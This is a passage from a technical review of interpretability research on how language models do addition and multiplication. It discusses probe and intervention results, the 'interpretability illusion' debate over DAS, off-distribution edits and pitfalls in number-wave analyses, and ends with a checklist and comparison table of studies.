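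This is stronger evidence for parallel work than the wave filters provide, because the researchers measured the internal state of each pathway as well as the final answer. It also counts against refinement, since the last-digit features don't depend on the estimate of 92 and almost no features represent the complete sum until the last layers.

The experiment could have missed some links between the pathways. The researchers held attention patterns fixed, so they would not have seen the rough pathway affect the last digit by changing those patterns. The features also come from the substitute, which doesn't reproduce the original MLPs perfectly. And reversing a feature's sign is a larger change than removing it, so the network may respond in ways it normally wouldn't.

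These tests also cover only one sum. Studying many sums is slow when people have to group the features by hand. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to group features from Gemma 2 2B. On arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

The altered answers are less helpful than the internal measurements. When the researchers reversed the features for the 6 in 36, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the units column. But when they reversed the features for the 9 in 59, it answered 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would suggest. The researchers warn against reading too much into these numbers.

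A cleaner swap used a citation to a journal whose volume 36 appeared in 1995. To predict the year, the model has to add 36 to 1959, and the features for adding 6 and 9 are active here too. Replacing them with features for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

None of these answers can separate the digit-wise account from the mixed one, because both 95 and 1995 end in 5, and no digit is more than 5 away from 5. For example, replacing the last digit of 95 with an 8 gives 98, which is also the nearest number to 95 that ends in 8. The sum 36 + 53 = 89 would be a better test. If the features for the last digit were swapped to give a 1, the digit-wise account would predict 81 and the mixed account 91.

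### When the sum becomes readable

Yan's *Addition in Four Movements* seems to show that the sum can be decoded before its individual digits in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. Yan trained separate linear probes on the last position at each of the 32 layers. Probes for the sum improved sharply around layer 16 and were almost always right from layer 19 on. Probes for the individual digits reached high, stable accuracy only after about layer 28. With the logit lens, the correct answer first ranked highest between layers 23 and 31. Yan interprets this as a progression from core computation to a more detailed representation of the result.

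Each sum probe had to distinguish only ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509. These share their hundreds and tens digits, so the probe had to find only the last digit. By layer 19, the probes can therefore read the most exact part of the answer within a narrow range, not its rough size. This result doesn't show that the model has a whole magnitude first and extracts the digits later.

The digit probes had a harder task. A probe for the units digit had to work for three-digit sums of any size, so it had to ignore large differences in the hundreds and tens. It also had fewer training examples, about 80 per digit on average compared with 320 for each sum. The digits might have become readable later simply because the probes for them needed a clearer signal.

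A better-matched set of probes still wouldn't establish an order of causes. Suppose attention has just copied 36 and 59 to the last position, and the network has not yet added them. If the state $h$ holds the two magnitudes $a$ and $b$ along separate directions, a linear probe can choose weights $w$ such that

$$w \cdot h = a + b$$

The probe then reads 95, but the probe did the addition, not the network. It can't do the same for the last digit. Adding two angles on the period-10 wave requires multiplying their sines and cosines, as in the identity given for the Clock algorithm, and a linear probe can only add these values. It will therefore fail to read the last digit of the sum until the network has combined the two numbers. So a linear probe can find the rough sum before the last digit even if the network computes the last digit first or never computes a rough sum.

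A linear probe could also detect a variable only after the network has started using it. The network might first use the variable in a form that the probe can't read, and later convert it to one that the probe can. Yan acknowledges that neither probes nor the logit lens can show what the model uses.

Multiplication illustrates this problem. Juan and colleagues tested Gemma 4 12B on products of a number below 100 and a single digit. Probes could read a product's rough size at layers where they still mostly failed to identify its exact value. The researchers consider this consistent with gradual refinement. But the best weighted sum of the two factors accounts for about 84% of the variation across all 1,000 products, so a probe could estimate the product quite well before the model had multiplied the factors.

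Their interventions suggest, if anything, the opposite order, with the exact last digit settled before the rough size. They used DAS to look for the product of the units column (7 × 6 = 42 in 37 × 6) and the result of the tens column, which includes the carry (3 × 6 + 4 = 22). The units product had its clearest effect on the answer around layer 36, while the tens result had a weaker effect spread over later layers.

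For addition, the equivalent test would swap the rough part and the last digit separately at every layer, and record where each swap starts to change the answer as predicted. The neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B suggest that both swaps might start to work at the same layer. The layer 18 MLP contains both neurons that write short waves and neurons that write long ones, which makes it unlikely that a rough sum forms several layers before the exact one.

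### A whole number or the next digit

A model that writes one digit at a time always writes a rough answer first, because the tens digit comes before the units digit. But experiments on Gemma 4 12B by Juan and colleagues are evidence against the idea that the model works out the units digit only after writing the tens digit.

The researchers split the 22 directions that control the answer into 9 that the output layer reads and 13 hidden ones. There are 9 because each of the ten digit tokens has its own output vector, and subtracting their average leaves nine independent directions that can favour one digit over another. The researchers rotated the axes of the 22-dimensional subspace so that nine of them contained all of its overlap with these directions.

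When the readable part came from 52 and the hidden part from 57, the second digit matched the hidden part in 77.6% of cases. The average probability of the 7 was 0.737, up from 0.010 when both parts came from 52. The swap barely changed the probability of the current digit, the shared 5, which went from 0.963 to 0.965.

The edit affected the units digit through attention. At the next position, its effect on the digit scores was small at layer 44 and jumped at layer 45, the first layer where attention could read the edited state. The model had therefore computed much of the information about the units digit before it output the tens digit.

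Juan and colleagues conclude that the hidden directions store an abstract number for later use. A simpler explanation is that they could store only the next digit. A test with 52 and 57 can't distinguish these explanations because both numbers start with 5.

Pairs with different first digits, such as 52 and 67, are more useful. For these pairs, the mixed edit produced the hybrid (57 in this example) in 51.6% of cases, while a matched edit produced its own answer in 74.5%, a ratio of about 69%. For pairs with the same first digit, the ratio was 87% (69.2% against 79.9%). If the hidden part held only the second digit, it shouldn't matter whether the 7 came from 57 or 67. The lower ratio suggests that the hidden part also contains something about the first digit, although it could also be lower because a state assembled from 52 and 67 is less natural.

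The researchers also picked out the right number from 20 candidates 75.5% of the time, which supports the same conclusion. Twenty numbers have at most ten different last digits, so even a perfect reading of the last digit would identify the right one at most half the time. The hidden part must therefore contain more than the next digit.

When a hidden 67 follows a written 5, the model usually answers 57, which means that at the next step later layers mostly take a last digit from the hidden part. If they treated it as a position on a magnitude scale, it should push the answer towards 59, the closest number in the fifties. So the hidden directions seem to contain information about the whole number, but the interventions show that the model uses them mainly to choose one digit.

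One control fits neither reading well. When the researchers replaced only the hidden part and kept the readable part, the model still gave its original answer in 75.9% of cases. Suppose the original answer is 31 and the new hidden part comes from 52. Whether the hidden part stores the digit 2 or the number 52, the answer should change to 32, but it usually stays 31. Something outside the hidden part must also help determine the second digit.

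The rest of the state may still represent 31 as a whole, which matches the 3 that the model has just written. When the experimenter also changes the readable part and the model writes a 5, the remaining traces of 31 no longer match, and the hidden part determines the next digit. The model's second digit would then depend on its first, which would suggest that it represents whole numbers rather than separate digits, but the published tests don't check this.

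The researchers are more cautious about their second model, Ministral-3-14B. In that model, the same kind of swap made the new second digit the top choice in 38.9% of cases, about as often as a matched edit produced its own second digit. They describe the result as temporal rather than digit-wise, and say it doesn't show that the hidden part is reserved for the second digit.

When Juan and colleagues asked Gemma 4 12B to repeat a number such as 43, its hidden directions arranged the numbers in much the same way as for sums. They made no edits in this task, but the similarity suggests that these directions hold a number the model is about to write, whether computed or copied.

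## Checking that a successful edit means what it seems to

When swapping activations along a few directions turns one answer into another, the model may store information about the answer along those directions, or the edit may have activated a pathway that the model wasn't using.

### A direction the model never used

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen with only two coordinates. Suppose the first coordinate differs between prompts but doesn't affect the output, while the second would affect the output but is zero on every prompt. The source state is (1, 0) and the base state is (−1, 0).

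An experimenter now patches along the diagonal direction (1, 1), scaled to unit length. The source's coordinate along this direction is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the base's is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}$ times the direction to the base:

$$h' = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, and the output changes. Patching either coordinate alone would not have changed the output, because the network ignores the first and the second is zero in both runs. Patching along the diagonal direction works because it uses information in the first coordinate to change the second, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. DAS can produce it because it searches for directions whose swapping gives the right output, regardless of how the swap does so.

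In a transformer, such directions are most likely to be inside an MLP, which expands its input into a longer list of activations and then compresses that list again. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP compresses 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. They used DAS to learn two directions for the order of the names. One was in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and the other was in the residual stream after that layer. They patched along each direction, then repeated the patch using only the part of the direction that later components read. Each score is the share of the model's preference for the right name that the patch removed. A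 score above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Where they patched | Learned direction | Readable part only | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP activations | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Most of the effect in the MLP came from the part that nothing downstream can read, whereas the three patches had roughly the same effect in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues could still find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding one is weak evidence of what the MLP has learned. They recommend patching the residual stream because every update to a position must pass through it.

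Feucht et al. and Mueller et al. searched the residual stream for number variables. The neuron swaps in *Modular Arithmetic* are more vulnerable to misleading results. If a swapped neuron and an unswapped one normally cancel each other out, the swap stops them from cancelling and produces an effect that neither has in ordinary sums.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these cases reflect how networks represent things and will be common, because there is no reason to expect a network's states to avoid directions that later layers ignore.

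Their main argument uses a toy network from the original paper. Its hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals $x$. The third coordinate carries the number to the output, but patching along (1, 1, 0) also makes the output match the source. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the patch gives the hidden state (3, 2, 1) and the output 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

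Wu and colleagues apply the test to the direction (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees the network uses. This direction is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. They calculate that patching along the second part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject (0, 0, 1).

This result depends on leaving the readable part shorter than a unit vector. A patch along a direction normally uses unit length, and with that correction the output is

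$$1 + \frac{(4 \times 0.2)(2 \times 0.4 + 0.2)}{0.4^2 + 0.2^2} = 5$$

which is the full effect. The reply mentions that the original code rescales the parts and says this would make the problem worse, but here it removes the problem. Rescaling doesn't vindicate the test, though. The readable part of the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0) points the same way as that of (0, 0, 1), so it also gives 5, and the test passes both. A network with a single output number is simply too small to show whether the test works. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so this problem doesn't carry over to the results in the table.

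I think the objections to the GPT-2 experiments are stronger. The MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. The graded score hides this because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 scores about 50%, even though the model still chooses the same name. Makelov and colleagues defend the score by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component matters if patching it halves the preference for the right name, even if that alone can't change the answer.

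Exact scoring isn't a complete safeguard either. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, the MLP directions did change the answers, and removing the unreadable part eliminated the effect. Wu and colleagues reply that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it might only produce one memorised answer.

The dispute is now fairly narrow. Both groups find that a direction in the residual stream controls the order of the names (about 70% and 75% of swaps succeed) and that one in the MLP barely does. Atticus Geiger, a developer of DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the published 2024 version of the paper it criticises. The two sides still disagree about whether a pathway that is active only under intervention belongs to the model's mechanism. Makelov and colleagues admit that nobody has a definition of the true mechanism good enough to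 settle this. For arithmetic, we want to know how the model adds when nobody is editing it, so a pathway that ordinary sums never use shouldn't count.

### States outside the normal range

In the two-coordinate example, no prompt produces the state (0, 1). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, looked at how often interventions create such states. They examined three methods in language models: adding the difference between two averages, rebuilding a state from learned features, and a DAS search on the price task that Wu and colleagues gave to Alpaca in 2023. They compared edited and natural states using the *earth mover's distance*, the average distance the points of one set would have to move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural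 states.

Swapping coordinates one at a time is almost certain to produce a state that matches no number. On a circle of period 100, the number 0 is at (1, 0) and the number 25 is at (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate of 0 into the state for 25 gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 times as far from the centre as any number on the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that boxes aligned with the axes are the only convex shapes that such swaps never leave.

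Leaving the normal range is sometimes harmless. If later layers use only a variable's sign, such as one that indicates whether the first number is larger, an unusual size doesn't affect the result. But adding the average difference between two groups of inputs can also activate a dormant unit. In one of their small networks, this difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the state (0, 0, 1, 0) changes the network's decision as intended, but only through a unit that is silent for every natural input in both groups. Yan's digit directions are also differences between averages, so modest edit strength alone doesn't rule this out.

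The same edit can also change the output in one context but not in another, so researchers should test an edit that works on "36+59=" in other prompt formats too.

Their proposed remedy is to add a penalty when training DAS. For each swap, the experimenter finds natural states with the variable values that the swap should produce, and averages them to get a target $h^*$. With $\hat{h}$ for the patched state, training then minimises

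$$L = L_{\text{DAS}} + \varepsilon \left[ \frac{1}{2} \lVert \hat{h} - h^* \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2} \cos(\hat{h}, h^*) \right]$$

On the price task, a small $\varepsilon$ reduced the distance from natural states without lowering IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, training with only a version of the penalty cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while more than 99% of swaps still succeeded. Directions with smaller distances also worked better on classes left out of training. Distance accounted for 73% of the variation across 30 training runs, but the runs mixed three training methods, which may explain some of that. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance lowers the risk of opening hidden routes but doesn't eliminate it.

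Applying this remedy to numbers can bias the result. In the earlier swap of the last digit of 81 into a run that answers 48, the digit-wise account predicts a natural state for 41, but the mixed account predicts a combination that no whole number has. Under the mixed account there is no natural state to use as a target, and choosing 41 or 51 would train the directions to favour one of the accounts. Plain DAS has the same bias if the experimenter trains it to print 41. It would be better to train on pairs such as 43 and 86, for which both accounts predict 46, and use pairs with different predictions only for the test.

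### Alignments that can fit anything

DAS can only rotate the axes of a state before swapping some coordinates. A more flexible method could apply any reversible function to the state, swap coordinates, and then invert the function. This might seem worth trying after the failed searches for a carry, since the carry could be represented non-linearly.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the function that translates between a network's states and a causal model's variables, almost any causal model fits almost any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that different inputs give different states in every layer and that every layer has states leading to each possible output. A network that adds one-token numbers plausibly meets them. Its state for "36+59=" differs from its state for every other sum, so the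 function can work as a lookup table. It can label each state with digits, a carry or a magnitude, and after a swap return whichever state makes the network output the predicted answer. The same network could then score 100% on both the digit-wise and the magnitude accounts.

This also happens in practice. When Sutter and colleagues used a flexible function on a name task like the one above, it reached nearly perfect IIA in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. But IIA stayed around 50% for one of the causal models in another task, apparently because the function wasn't flexible enough. IIA on the name task was also low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training.

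A high DAS score is meaningful partly because DAS is restricted to rotations. We don't need to lift that restriction for waves and helices, because a digit circle, though curved, lies in a plane spanned by two straight directions, which DAS can swap. If no set of directions captures a carry, a more flexible search might still succeed, but its success would mean little unless the same search failed on a model that can't add.

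Linear searches can overfit too. A search for 16 directions out of 4,096 has 16 × 4,080 = 65,280 free parameters, but there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 to add. Dalton's much larger carry subspaces had around 4.2 million. Such searches may not always fit noise, though. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the linear score rose during training along with the model's ability, while the most flexible function scored nearly perfectly from the start. They find this suggestive but say they can't justify it formally, and the linear score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy.

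### Waves without readable digits

Overly flexible methods can find structure that the model doesn't use, and so can simple plots. As mentioned earlier, Fu and colleagues found a strong period-10 wave in the number embeddings of an LSTM from which a linear probe couldn't read the last digit, which is the remainder after division by 10. They also prove that this can happen however strong the wave is, using a formula that places each number $n$ on a line:

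$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor$$

The strength at period 10 depends only on $A$, while $B$ determines whether numbers with the same last digit stay together. With $A = 5$ and $B = 31$, the number 48 is at 164, between 51 at 160 and 52 at 165. This mixes the last digits so much that a linear classifier trying to identify them for the numbers from 0 to 999 would do barely better than the 10% expected by chance. With $B = 50$, the formula becomes $5n$, a plain number line, but the strength at period 10 is the same. Researchers should therefore check whether the strength at period 10 is a peak compared with neighbouring periods, though even a clear peak doesn't show that the last digit is readable.

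The waves can come from how often each number occurs in the training text alone. Fu and colleagues replaced every number in a transformer's training text with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency, which removed any link between a number and its context. The trained model still had the waves, but the probe's score for the last digit fell from 85 to chance.

Tokenisation also matters. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on sums with numbers of up to nine digits, which take several tokens, the models developed clear waves and their accuracy on remainders was nearly perfect. With three-digit sums, where every number is one token, the waves depended on the random seed and the training algorithm, and accuracy on remainders stayed near chance. In a long sum, each output token holds only three digits, so the model has to add modulo 1000, which a one-token sum never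 requires. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that GPT-2-XL showed no short waves when trained from scratch on one-token sums.

These results concern number embeddings and linear probes, so they don't undermine experiments that change the answer by replacing or removing waves. But they mean that a plot of waves can't substitute for such experiments.

### A checklist for number experiments

Seven checks follow from these problems and from the studies in earlier sections.

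- Compare the edit with random and shuffled versions. Random directions should match the real ones in number and in the size of the change. For a learned alignment, the experimenter should also repeat the search on a model with random weights, and on data with the number labels shuffled. If these searches succeed too, the method is flexible enough to fit anything.
- Hold out numbers as well as sums. In a random split of the 10,000 sums, almost every number in the test set also appears in training. Holding out 36 means removing every sum that contains it. To test a claim about digits, it is better still to hold out a whole digit value.
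- Score exact answers and record what the model printed, with a graded score only as a supplement.
- Count separately how often the target digit changes as intended and how often the other digits stay the same. When another digit changes, record the direction, because the mixed account predicts particular changes of ten.
- Report the edit's strength relative to the natural difference between two numbers, and its success at several strengths. The distance from each edited state to the nearest natural one is also useful.
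- Keep the errors. Many experimenters use only sums that the model gets right, which makes swaps easier to interpret. But if a variable really determines the answer, it should also account for the wrong answers. Outputs that aren't numbers belong in the total too. If 200 swaps give 100 hits and 60 outputs without a number, the success rate is 50%, and dropping the 60 would raise it to 71%.
- Test a model with whole-number tokens and one with single-digit tokens. A method that finds nothing in one of them may still work in the other.

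The table lists how the main studies handled some of these points.

| Study | What the edit changes | Strength | Comparison or test of generality | Score | Number tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Adds a magnitude direction | Fixed step of 2 | Rescaled copy of the state | Any larger answer | Single digits |
| Levy and Geva | Reverses a digit circle | 19 times natural length | Randomly chosen numbers | Exact and near answers | Whole numbers |
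| *Modular Arithmetic* | Swaps groups of neurons | Natural values | Other combinations of the digits | Exact answer | Both |
| Du and colleagues | Resets 50 to 100 neurons | Zero or average values | Random neurons | Intended digit | Whole numbers |
| Yan | Exchanges digit directions | Half or all of the natural difference | Random and mismatched rotations | Exact answer | Whole numbers |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Replaces the whole state with a helix | Fitted values | Shuffled and held-out numbers | Logit of one answer | Whole numbers |
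| Feucht and colleagues | Sets waves to a chosen number | 10 times natural length | Probes from sums, tested on dates and times | Probability of the answer | Whole numbers |
| Mueller and colleagues | Swaps 16 directions for the carry | Natural values | Random and controlled pairs | Exact answer | Both |
| Dalton | Swaps about 2,100 directions for the carry | Natural values | New pairs of sums | Exact answer, other digits counted | Model writes out its working |
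| Juan and colleagues | Swaps 16 or 22 directions for the answer | Natural values | Held-out sums in another format | Exact answer | Both |

Three of these studies cover both kinds of tokenisation, but each compares models from different families, which also differ in training data and design. A difference between Llama and Gemma might therefore have nothing to do with tokenisation. A cleaner test would train two models of the same design on the same text, one with each kind of tokenisation, and run the same swaps on both.
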